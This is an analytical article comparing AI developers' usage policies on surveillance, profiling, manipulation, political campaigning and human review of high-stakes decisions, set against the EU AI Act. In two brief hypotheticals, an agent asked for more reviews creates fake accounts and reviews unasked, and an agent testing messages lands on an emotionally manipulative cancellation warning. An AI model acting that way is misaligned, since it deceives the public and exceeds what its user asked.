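# Acceptable-use restrictions on AI agents: surveillance, manipulation and unauthorised access

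## What acceptable-use policies are and whom they bind

An acceptable-use policy, which some companies call a usage policy, is a set of binding rules in which the maker of an AI model lists its forbidden uses. The rules bind because the company writes them into a contract that customers accept, or into the licence that comes with a downloaded model, and a customer who breaks them can lose access. Websites, cloud hosts and schools had such policies long before AI companies did. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, finds one of the closest parallels in public libraries' rules for their 3D printers, some of which forbid patrons to print untraceable guns. A general-purpose AI model can write nearly anything, just as a 3D printer can make nearly any object, so the owners of both have to spell out what is forbidden.

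The forbidden uses range from child abuse material to plagiarism, and include spying on people, manipulating them, and getting into systems or content without permission. Related rules cover high-stakes decisions, meaning those that materially affect a person's rights, money, health, housing, work or access to services. Developers mostly allow AI to help with these decisions on condition of human review, which means that a person who can change or stop the AI's recommendation must check it before it takes effect.

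### From the end user to the developer

When a recruiter who works alone pays for a hiring assistant and asks it to find out what a job candidate has been posting online, she is the end user. The software firm that sells her the assistant is the deployer, a customer that builds a product or an internal system on someone else's model. If that model is Claude, the developer is Anthropic, which made the model and wrote the acceptable-use policy. If the firm gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), then AWS is an intermediary, a term that also covers resellers and routing services that pass other people's requests on to a model.

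The recruiter has a contract with the software firm and with nobody else in the chain. The software firm has a contract with Anthropic, even though its requests run through Amazon's service. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude there, and customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms. If the firm had picked one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the same service, AWS would have been the seller, and the model's public licence would have applied.

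Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of other companies' products. This does not make those end users parties to a contract, and Anthropic relies on the deployer, its customer, to hold them to the policy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow a customer and its users to use Claude only in line with the policy. If any of those users breaks it, Anthropic may suspend the customer, and the customer must cover third parties' claims that arise from the breach. In its May 2024 terms, Anthropic asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to keep their users within the rules.

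SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), which sells the Grok models, is more explicit in its *Terms of Service* (2026), which rule out any direct contract between the company and an end user. They require the customer to have enforceable terms with its own users that protect SpaceXSI at least as well as SpaceXSI's own agreement and policy do. A term like this, which makes a deployer hold its users to the developer's rules, is called a flow-down clause. SpaceXSI also lets end users build products for users of their own, so the chain can grow longer. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 likewise makes the customer responsible for everyone who uses OpenAI's services through the customer's application. If one of them breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and can suspend it itself if the customer doesn't.

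Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required businesses to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. Ordinary applications that use an OpenAI model do not need approval, although OpenAI vetted applications individually in its early years.

Someone who uses the developer's own app contracts with the developer directly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run without the developer's servers, may have no dealings with any company beyond accepting a licence. Klyman doubts how enforceable such a licence is. It rests on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. The developer also has few ways to see what people do with their copies.

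### Law, contract, refusal and block

Four different things might stop the recruiter, and people often treat them as one.

She may be breaking the law. Privacy statutes apply to her regardless of Anthropic's views, and the European Union bans some of the uses that developers forbid. Regulators and courts enforce these laws.

Someone who uses an AI agent to track a person's online activities without consent may be causing a breach of contract. Anthropic forbids such tracking even where the law allows it. A developer can relax its own rules, though not a statute, and OpenAI grants exceptions to approved partners case by case.

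Developers train models to refuse certain requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer what the model learns to say. As Klyman explains, an acceptable-use policy applies to the user's behaviour, while this training shapes the model's. The two differ in scope. For example, many developers train their models to be polite, but no rule stops a user from writing something rude.

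A safeguard classifier is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and flags or blocks those likely to break the rules. Because it judges likelihood, it will sometimes block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". For example, someone who tests a company's network with the owner's permission is within the rules but may still trigger the cyber safeguards. Anthropic has a programme through which such people can apply for adjusted safeguards.

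The opposite mismatch, where a use breaches the policy but the safeguards don't catch it, matters more for enforcement. Suppose the recruiter has the assistant rank a hundred applicants and then rejects the bottom ninety without anyone reviewing them. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review such a ranking before it is used to make a decision. The breach is the recruiter's failure to have this done after the assistant produces the ranking. The ranking looks the same whether or not anyone reviews it, so it gives the model no reason to refuse and the classifier no reason to flag it.

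### When the AI acts by itself

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a user's accounts. A chatbot without tools would answer the recruiter's request with text, perhaps some advice on where to look. An agent might log in to her account on a professional network, open the candidate's profile, search other sites for the same name and save what it finds. Policies from the chatbot years dealt largely with text, listing the kinds of content that users may not generate and some forbidden fields of use. For agents, rules written for text also have to work for actions.

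Developers have added wording on agents to their terms and policies. Anthropic holds users responsible for the agents they build or deploy, including what those agents do "through tools, browsers, or connected systems". OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for an agent's actions and for giving it oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI's usage policies now apply the human-review rule to transactions and submissions as well as to decisions. Where a model drives equipment that could injure someone, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to watch it and stop it at any time.

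An AI agent's actions also involve people who never agreed to any policy. Authorisation, which is permission to enter a system or use content, can come from the user, the account holder or the site's owner, and they may disagree. For example, a recruiter can give an agent her password to a professional network that forbids scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. The question of whose permission counts rarely arose when chatbots only gave advice.

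Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes for them, and they promise that directing Claude to act will not break the policy. Anthropic also warns in the document that Actions may not "operate as you intended". A user can therefore be in breach because of an action she neither asked for nor foresaw.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) object to making users responsible for an AI service's outputs, even when those outputs are plain text. They read the terms of six consumer services as of 6 November 2025, with two people answering 59 questions about each. All six services made the user solely responsible for outputs, and none explained how a user could control them. The objection looks stronger for agents, since a user can delete a bad paragraph but often cannot take back a payment or a sent message.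 Developers argue that the user decides what access, authority and instructions the agent gets, which is how OpenAI introduces its own clause. That argument seems fair when the user is a software firm that can test its agent and limit its permissions, but much less convincing when the user is someone who clicked "allow" on a consumer app.

### Klyman's survey of 2024

The most detailed count of what these policies contain is Klyman's, from April 2024. Klyman started from an existing catalogue of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and looked for each developer's binding use restrictions. Klyman checked the terms of service on the developer's website first, then the licence of its best-known model, then any separate document that either of these made binding. Klyman found policies from 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main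 models.

Klyman then went through every policy line by line and listed each distinct forbidden use. The finished list had 127 entries, and Klyman checked all the policies against it in a second pass. A policy scored 1 on an entry if it named that use in nearly identical language, and 0 otherwise.

The policies varied widely in how many of the 127 uses they named. Anthropic's named 69, Cohere's and OpenAI's named 46 each, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates named only 6. Of the 30 developers, 26 explicitly banned false or misleading information, 21 banned privacy violations and 7 banned surveillance.

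These numbers measure how explicit a policy is, which can differ from how strict it is. All 30 developers banned content that breaks the law, so a developer with a six-item list may have forbidden illegal wiretapping without naming it.

Klyman also scored the similarity of each pair of policies as the share of the 127 entries on which both had the same mark. Because a restriction missing from both policies counts as agreement, two short policies score high even if they have no restrictions in common. The Technology Innovation Institute's 6 restrictions and the 7 of Together, an American company, can differ on at most 13 entries, so the pair was certain to score about 0.9 or higher. AWS was then distributing Anthropic's models alongside those of six other developers, Amazon included, and Anthropic scored below 0.6 against every one of them. These scores are more informative because policy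 length alone does not explain them. Anthropic and Cohere, with 69 and 46 restrictions, could have scored as high as 0.82. An intermediary enforcing each developer's policy faithfully would have had to apply several quite different sets of rules.

Dozens of developers had no policy at all for their models. The seven examples that Klyman lists all came with downloadable weights:

- Alibaba's Qwen-VL
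- EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX 20B
- Meta's MusicGen-Large
- Microsoft's Phi-2
- Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B
- Databricks' MPT-30B
- xAI's Grok-1

Meta, Mistral and Databricks did have policies for other models, so the missing policies did not always reflect a company's general attitude. Some of the seven were research releases, and use restrictions might have deterred people from testing them for flaws. Klyman also suggests a commercial motive, since cautious corporate lawyers may steer their companies towards models without restrictions. Several of these models came with a model card, a published description that often includes intended uses, but a model card is not a contract and nobody can enforce it.

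### Since the survey

Klyman's figures of 69 and 46 apply to policies that Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced. OpenAI moved to a single set of rules for all its products in October 2025 and revised it a year later. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the latest revision clarified the requirements for high-stakes uses and added the approval rule for intermediaries, among other changes.

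Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. By then xAI, whose Grok-1 had been on the list of models without a policy, had a range of prohibitions and a clause on high-stakes automation. Coverage of surveillance was still thin. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a category of rules on surveillance and law enforcement, and Google had a single clause against tracking people without their consent. The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic and OpenAI, since Davidson and colleagues took their categories from those two companies' headings.

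The current text of a developer's policy is the best available evidence of what the developer forbids, but it is almost no evidence of what the developer actually stops. Klyman reports that in 2024 Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative-AI policy. Pandit and colleagues read the terms of six services. All six mentioned automated filtering, but none described the methods or made clear which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. Some contracts also limit what the developer could find out later. Under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs, SpaceXSI deletes both within an hour and keeps no logs of them, even for safety.

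A policy can still change behaviour without enforcement. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers dislike risk, and most individuals because they never wanted the forbidden content. Rules against surveillance and intrusion are mainly aimed at people who fit neither description. Evidence on whether anything stops them has to come from experiments, court records and threat reports, which are developers' published accounts of misuse they have found and stopped. Threat reports cover only the misuse that the developer caught and chose to write about.

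## What the written rules say about surveillance and profiling

Anthropic's current rules on surveillance took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's on 20 November. Although both companies are American, they borrowed from Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans a short list of AI uses outright. The borrowed rules deal mainly with faces, scores and predictions about crime. Article 5 doesn't ban following one named person around the internet and recording what turns up, which an AI agent with a browser makes easy. In the EU, general privacy law covers this kind of surveillance. The companies had to write their own wording for it, and their wording differs a great deal.

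### Tracking people and collecting information about them

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers surveillance and profiling in a line or two. Microsoft requires its business customers to follow its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, April 2025). SpaceXSI (2026) revised its acceptable-use policy in August 2026, and Mistral, a French developer, has a short *Usage Policy*. The table compares the main rules on watching a person or collecting information about them, excluding those on biometrics and scoring.

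| Company | What users may not do | Information covered | Role of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Target or track a person or their property by monitoring, live or in stored data | Location, biometrics, movements, online activities, communications, associations | Lifts the ban |
| OpenAI | Aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute information about people | Private or sensitive information | Lifts the ban |
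| Microsoft | Carry out ongoing surveillance or persistent tracking | Any personal data | Lifts the ban if valid |
| Google | Track or monitor people | Not specified | Lifts the ban |
| SpaceXSI | Stalk, dox, spy or infringe privacy | Not specified | Not mentioned |
| Mistral | Generate content that invades privacy | Not specified | Mentioned only for likeness and voice |

Anthropic's rule is the broadest in most respects. It applies whether or not the information is public, and whatever the user wants it for. It also covers "analysis of previously collected data", so it applies equally to a manager who gives Claude last year's chat logs to find out what one employee was doing and to one who watches the chat live.

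Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, identifies that phrase as a new emphasis, although Anthropic described most of the November changes as clarifications of what it already enforced. Cornelißen advises that a feature which analyses individual employees' messages needs consent or another sound legal basis. Anthropic's text looks stricter because its tracking rule mentions only consent, whereas European privacy law lets employers process personal data on several other grounds. An employer could therefore comply with the law and still breach the policy. Anthropic doesn't define consent, so it is unclear whether a clause in an employment contract would count.

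Anthropic also forbids building or improving tools designed for the surveillance it prohibits. This matters for coding agents because someone can have Claude write a tracking app without showing it a real person's data. A separate rule, in Anthropic's section on computer intrusion, bans tools that monitor devices without the system owner's authorisation. An employer that owns a work laptop can authorise software to monitor the employee who uses it, so the software can comply with the intrusion rule and still break the surveillance rule.

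Anthropic's surveillance section exempts several activities, including tracking that people have agreed to (such as a consumer app they have opted into or fraud checks on a bank account), aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research and journalism. The exemption doesn't apply if someone uses any of these for a purpose the section prohibits.

For agents, Anthropic publishes a list of examples, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, and four of them concern surveillance or data collection:

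- monitoring people's online activities, behaviour or movements "without notification or consent"
- compiling profiles based on people's protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances
- using facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites
- mass surveillance across several sites in order to send messages or take other targeted action

The first example suggests that telling someone about the monitoring might be enough, but the policy requires consent. The second and third are stricter than the policy because they make no exception for people who consent. A recruiter whose agent uploads a candidate's photo to a face-search site would fall under the third. When Anthropic introduced the examples, its *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that they do not replace or supersede the policy, so the policy should prevail where the two conflict. A user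 who had read only the help page could easily get this wrong.

OpenAI forbids attempts to compromise people's privacy, including by monitoring or profiling their "private or sensitive information" without authorisation. On an ordinary reading, a person's public posts are neither private nor sensitive. But combining many public facts can reveal something private, such as where a woman's children go to school and when she collects them, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its rule covers that. An agent can combine such facts in minutes, so the gap matters more than it did when OpenAI's products only answered questions.

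Microsoft avoids that gap by covering any of a person's personal data. But the words "ongoing" and "persistent" leave a different gap, because they arguably don't cover an agent that searches once, writes a report and stops. Microsoft also bans unlawful tracking, but that ban adds little where the law permits the search. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026), the company's terms have stated since June 2026 that the code also applies to models that Microsoft hosts but does not provide. A deployer using another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud may therefore have to satisfy two different surveillance rules.

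Google's one-line ban on tracking or monitoring people without consent has neither of these gaps. But Google lists it among the kinds of content that users may not generate or distribute, and an agent that watches someone's accounts may produce no content until it finds something. Read literally, the ban might not cover the watching itself, though a court or a moderator would probably apply it anyway. Google also bans using personal data without "legally-required consent", which adds nothing where the law requires no consent. And it may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

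SpaceXSI bans stalking, espionage and doxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). Its examples of privacy violations involve sexualised images, impersonation and defamatory portrayals. Someone who collects public information about a person over time, but never publishes it or frightens anyone, might not fall into any of these categories. SpaceXSI's consumer terms of October 2026 hold the user responsible even if Grok does the collecting by itself.

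Mistral's ban on content that invades privacy is a single sentence, followed by an example about copying someone's likeness or voice without consent. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had stored this wording by May 2026. The June 2026 edits in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) concern a product name and the handling of reports, so the privacy rule seems to be unchanged. The November 2025 version of the policy excluded Mistral's open models, as well as products running on a customer's or partner's servers, so it would not cover someone who downloads an open Mistral model to compile files on people.

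### What the companies took from the EU AI Act

Article 5 applies to organisations that supply or use AI in the EU. Those that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or seven percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to SpaceDaily. A customer who breaks a developer's policy usually risks losing their account.

Microsoft says its code is an attempt to align with regulations such as the AI Act. The wording of Anthropic's policy shows that it also draws on the Act. Anthropic forbids using biometric data to sort people by race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, or sexuality. Article 5 of the Act lists the same traits in the same order, in nearly identical words. Microsoft copied the list too, along with the Act's exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data.

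The companies changed the other bans more.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Microsoft bans the same thing in almost the same words. OpenAI bans any facial recognition database made without the consent of the people in it, even one built from staff photographs rather than scraped images. Anthropic's restriction applies even without a database, because it treats facial recognition itself as a form of tracking that needs consent.

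The Act's ban on identifying people in real time in public spaces applies only to law enforcement, with exceptions for cases such as a specific terrorist threat. OpenAI's version of the ban applies to everyone and has no exceptions, so a shop cannot use its models to recognise banned customers at the door. Microsoft requires its own approval before anyone uses its services to identify people by face or voice. It bars state and local police departments in the United States from using its services for facial recognition at all. Police elsewhere may not use them for real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn ones, to identify people in uncontrolled surroundings.

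The EU's ban on social scoring covers ratings based on people's social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only where the rating leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to the setting the data came from. SpaceDaily gives the example of using unrelated personal data to rank how likely people are to default on a loan. Microsoft's ban also applies only where the rating leads to harmful or unfair treatment. OpenAI has no such condition and says users may never evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. Read literally, this rules out a personality quiz that someone takes about herself. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean that, since it mentions social scoring and profiling in brackets, but it gives no test for distinguishing such a quiz from social scoring.

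Anthropic forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". This rule covers harmless scores, which the Act does not forbid, but it seems to allow a harmful score if people are notified. Under the Act, neither notice nor consent would make a forbidden score lawful. Anthropic separately forbids breaking the law, so the difference matters mostly outside the EU.

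Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep the word "solely", so their bans may not cover a system that also uses some evidence about an actual offence. Microsoft also keeps the Act's exception for tools that help a human assess whether verifiable facts link someone to a crime. Anthropic is much stricter. It prohibits predictive policing whatever the prediction is based on, as well as having Claude suggest whom to investigate, arrest, charge or release.

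Police can still use Claude for legal research and analysis. In 2025, Anthropic removed its listed exceptions for back-office and analytical tools because they made the rules hard to follow, but said the same uses were still allowed. OpenAI instead decides case by case. Its previous policy required approval for national security and intelligence work, and the November 2026 version adds law enforcement. Both companies can also agree special terms with governments.

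**Emotions.** The EU AI Act forbids inferring people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI's rule is nearly identical. Anthropic extends the ban to every setting and keeps the exception. Microsoft's rule also covers every setting and has no exception, but it applies only to inferences from physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions and speech patterns. Anthropic's rule has no such limit, so as written it would prohibit a customer-service tool that flags angry emails. Companies commonly want this feature, and Anthropic probably didn't have it in mind when writing the rule.

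Copying these bans into a policy extends them to countries that have no such law and lets the developer act without waiting for a regulator, but only for as long as the company keeps the text. According to Somantix Ledger's *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, a newsletter entry, Meta split the terms for its AI assistant into four regional versions and added six of the EU's prohibitions to the global text. Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*, another entry, reports that Meta removed six such prohibitions, including bans on harmful social scoring, predictive policing and scraping faces, which shortened its list of forbidden activities from 14 to 8. The entries do not make clear which edit came last. If the removal came last, Article 5 still protects users in Europe, but people elsewhere have lost a protection that existed only in Meta's terms. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*,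 a separate policy for people who download its models, opens with a general ban on violating the law or others' rights.

Mistral, the one European company in the comparison, copied none of the list into its usage policy. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) instead make the company and each customer responsible for their own duties under the AI Act. SpaceXSI's policy has no clause on biometrics or scoring either.

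### One request from four people

Suppose someone tells an agent to gather everything public about a named woman. The user might be a journalist, a landlord, a former partner or a data broker, which is a company that collects and sells personal information. The agent can't tell which from the instruction alone, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies apply quite differently to each.

The surveillance section of Anthropic's policy expressly exempts journalists, provided their work doesn't serve a purpose the section prohibits. But the section prohibits tracking people without their consent, which investigative reporters routinely do to ministers and executives. If tracking itself counts as a prohibited purpose, the exemption protects almost nothing. A more sensible reading is that it protects reporting unless the reporter means to harass someone or is collecting information for somebody else's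 surveillance. Anthropic doesn't define journalism, so a blogger with a grudge could also try to claim the exemption. The exemption doesn't extend to the policy's separate privacy section, which still bars reporters from collecting non-public contact details without permission.

OpenAI's privacy rules have no exemption for journalism. A reporter who is investigating a woman and asks an agent only for public information about her is probably safe at first. But if the agent finds something sensitive, such as an illness that a relative mentioned in a public post, using it would require the woman's authorisation, which people under investigation rarely give.

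The landlord wants to know whether the woman would make a good tenant. Under Anthropic's policy, whether the search is allowed depends on her consent and on the meaning of "track". Reading years of her old posts looks like analysis of previously collected data about her online activities, but a landlord could reply that a single search before signing a lease isn't tracking. If she agreed to the search on the application form, it doesn't matter whether it counts as tracking. A trustworthiness score would need her consent or at least notice.

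Under OpenAI's policy, the landlord can probably collect her public posts. But if he asks the agent whether she seems reliable, the agent is evaluating an individual by her behaviour and traits, which OpenAI prohibits even if the person consents. A signed consent form therefore helps the landlord under Anthropic's policy but may be useless under OpenAI's.

In the case of the **former partner**, Anthropic prohibits compiling dossiers in order to "harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". This rule depends on the user's purpose, which a stalker is unlikely to reveal. The tracking rule applies whatever the purpose, so it would forbid a former partner from using Claude to follow the woman's accounts even if he never contacted her. It would also forbid a woman from using Claude to find out whether a violent ex-husband has moved to her town, because Anthropic has no exemption for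 self-protection.

OpenAI bans harassment and intimidation, but someone who quietly reads a woman's public accounts hasn't yet done either. Its general ban on attempts to compromise people's privacy is probably broad enough to cover him, though the examples that follow it all concern private or sensitive information. The AI Act wouldn't help the woman, because it places no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons.

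Anthropic prohibits combining personal data from several sources into profiles for sale without people's awareness and agreement, but only when this is "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". A data broker that sells to stalkers is plainly in breach, but one that sells to advertisers may not be. Many brokers don't know what each buyer will do with a profile.

That condition also matters for the landlord's search. If compiling a profile without consent always counted as tracking, every broker covered by the rule would already be doing something prohibited, and the condition would have no effect. Anthropic therefore seems to have assumed that some profiles can be compiled without tracking anybody, which supports the landlord's argument that a single search is allowed. The opposite argument relies on the tracking rule's wording about stored data, and the policy doesn't settle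 which is right.

OpenAI is stricter with the broker. It might allow a bare file of public facts, but brokers make much of their money by sorting people into groups, such as those who are probably pregnant or in debt. OpenAI forbids this whoever the buyer is, because it classifies people by personal traits and often infers sensitive attributes as well.

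## What the written rules say about manipulation and high-stakes decisions

A list of people who are probably in debt is valuable to someone who wants to influence them, perhaps by selling them a loan. The surveillance rules cover how the list is compiled. Developers have separate rules on how AI may try to change people's minds and whether it may decide who gets the loan.

### Three ways to define manipulation

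A rule can define manipulation by technique, such as lying or flashing a message too briefly for anyone to notice. It can also define manipulation by intent, so that a message counts only if the sender means to impair the reader's judgement, or by effect, so that it counts only if the reader decides badly or comes to harm.

The EU AI Act combines these definitions. According to the text in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead someone to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains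 in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must be met.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the final ban applies even without intent to manipulate, since a distorting effect on people's behaviour is enough.

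Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, whatever technique it uses. The ban again applies only if the AI materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is at least likely.

Anthropic's main clause resembles Article 5(1)(a) with most of the conditions removed. It forbids products and services that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". The distortion doesn't have to be material, and nobody has to suffer significant harm. It is unclear whether "to distort" requires the product's maker to intend the distortion or only requires the technique to produce it. Because the clause covers only products and services, it doesn't apply to a man who has Claude write one manipulative letter to his sister.

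A separate Anthropic clause bans products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm", but few companies intend such harm. A company whose companion app makes lonely users feel guilty about logging off wants their subscription fees, so the main clause is more likely to cover the app. Another clause repeats the Act's list of vulnerabilities almost word for word, but applies only to deceptive or abusive practices, such as predatory lending.

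OpenAI forbids using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities, but it doesn't define manipulation.

Advertising shows why nobody has found a good definition of manipulation. Every advertiser intends to change what people buy, and every successful advert leads someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Many techniques, such as background music or prices ending in 99, work largely without the buyer noticing. The AI Act's preamble states that common and lawful commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Future of Privacy Forum adds that complying with other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, can help a company show compliance with these two bans. This helps European advertisers somewhat, but not developers whose customers work in countries without such laws.

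Agents make the problem worse because they can find a manipulative message by trial and error. Suppose a streaming company asks an agent to reduce cancellations and lets it test forty messages on customers. The most effective one is a warning that the customer's children will lose their saved programmes. The warning is true, so it isn't deceptive, and nobody at the company chose it to upset parents. To show that it impaired parents' decisions, someone would have to compare customers who saw it with customers who didn't, and only the company has that data. Even with that proof, the AI Act probably wouldn't apply, because one more month's fee is hardly significant harm. Anthropic's main clause might apply, because it has no harm threshold, but the company could reply that the warning told parents something they needed to know.

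### Deceptive campaigns and political campaigning

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by forbidding conduct that is easier to recognise. In politics, Anthropic mainly forbids deception, while OpenAI forbids even honest campaigning at scale.

In June 2024, Anthropic had a blanket ban on using Claude to promote candidates, parties or political positions. It narrowed the ban in 2025, after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, but continued to forbid voter targeting as "misleading or invasive". The clause, quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), barred "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". The November 2026 version of the policy no longer contains it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents the new elections section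 as a further refinement of political rules that the company has adjusted in every version.

A campaign can now have Claude write a different letter to each of 20,000 voters, as long as the letters are truthful and don't hide who sent them. The surveillance rules still limit the data the campaign can use. If it chooses its arguments by going through voters' old posts, it is arguably tracking their online activities without consent.

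There is a reasonable case for dropping the targeting clause. Campaigns have long sent pensioners letters about pensions, and few people would call that manipulation. But targeting can mislead without any false statements. A candidate can stress lower taxes in letters to one street and better services in letters to the next, and no voter sees both. Anthropic bans misleading political information as well as false information, so the two letters together might break the rule, but someone would have to compare them to find out.

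While it relaxed the rule on targeting, Anthropic gathered its rules on deception into a new section. Anthropic says that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had already prohibited this, but in clauses scattered over four sections. The new section applies to commercial as well as political deception and covers, among other things:

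- fake people, accounts, organisations or news outlets that mislead the public about who is speaking or how many people agree
- messages meant to influence public opinion or officials whose sponsor is deliberately hidden
- networks of seemingly independent websites with a common source
- sites planted to influence search engines or AI answers while misrepresenting their origin or independence
- tools for running any such campaign

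Most of these rules depend on facts that an investigator can check, such as who paid for a message or who controls an account, so nobody has to show that a reader's judgement suffered. But several also require a purpose, which is hard to apply when an agent acts for someone. If a restaurant owner tells an agent to get more five-star reviews, the agent might open accounts and write the reviews itself, though the owner never asked for fakes. The clause on fake accounts covers those made "in order to mislead people", but the owner would probably be in breach even without that purpose, because Anthropic holds users responsible for their agents.

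OpenAI's previous policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, and the company kept the ban in November 2026. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, openly or by implication. Nobody may use OpenAI's services to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. The ban applies even if a person checks the messages before they go out.

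OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* still allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for internal memos, budgets, data analysis, translation, everyday writing and speeches that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it limits some campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

OpenAI doesn't have to judge whether a campaign's claims are true, which is an advantage for a company with users in many countries, but it must decide what counts as "scaled", and it gives no number. Its prohibited examples include posts and comments, with no mention of quantity, so a volunteer who wants help with one post about a school tax can't be sure it is allowed. The ban mainly hurts honest campaigns. A covert operation with fake accounts would break either company's rules and probably wouldn't be deterred by them, whereas a council candidate with no money for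 staff loses cheap help with her emails.

There is little public evidence on how many people break these rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%. If that is a share of the whole sample, it comes to about five conversations, too few for a precise estimate. A campaign that sends thousands of messages would also be more likely to use the developer platform than the consumer app.

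### Decisions that need a human reviewer

Anthropic lists 11 areas in which its rules on high-stakes decisions apply:

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Law | Advising someone on a legal case; drafting papers for them to file |
| Medicine | Making a diagnosis; changing a dose |
| Finance | Recommending a particular investment; preparing a tax return |
| Credit | Refusing a loan; setting its interest rate |
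| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applications; starting an eviction |
| Employment | Screening candidates; setting pay or shifts |
| Education and credentials | Deciding admissions; grading a final exam |
| Access to healthcare | Setting priority on a waiting list |
| Public benefits and services | Deciding who qualifies and how much they get |
| Legal status and disputes | Deciding an asylum claim or an arbitration |

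The current categories omit criminal justice because Anthropic forbids using Claude for criminal justice decisions, even with a reviewer. Rijo notes that the previous policy had seven broader categories, including one for automatically generated content for publication. A news site no longer needs human review to publish articles written by Claude.

In the 11 areas, Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" the AI's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, plus a licence if the work legally requires one, and remains responsible for the result. The user must also clearly tell the person who gets the advice, or the person the decision is about, that AI helped produce it, but doesn't have to say which AI.

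In 2025, Anthropic said that these requirements applied only to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The current version drops that wording and excludes business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. The rules therefore clearly cover an employer's internal ranking of job applicants. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic considers the duties themselves unchanged.

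A woman who asks Claude about her own tax return is an odd case. Advising an individual on their taxes is on the list, so under a literal reading a qualified person would have to check the answer before she sees it, which is impossible in a chat app. Anthropic probably means the requirements to apply only to people who use Claude to advise or decide about somebody else, which would make more sense, but it doesn't say so in the text.

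Anthropic also excludes general information, explanations of decisions that a qualified person has already made, and work that relates to a high-stakes decision without recommending an outcome. These exclusions seem harmless, but two others leave more room to avoid the rules.

The rules on high-stakes decisions don't cover internal research and summaries unless they are the final recommendation. A caseworker with two hundred files may read only Claude's summaries, and a summary that opens with two missed payments but omits the illness that caused them can determine the caseworker's decision. Since Claude recommended nothing, the rules require neither a qualified reviewer nor disclosure.

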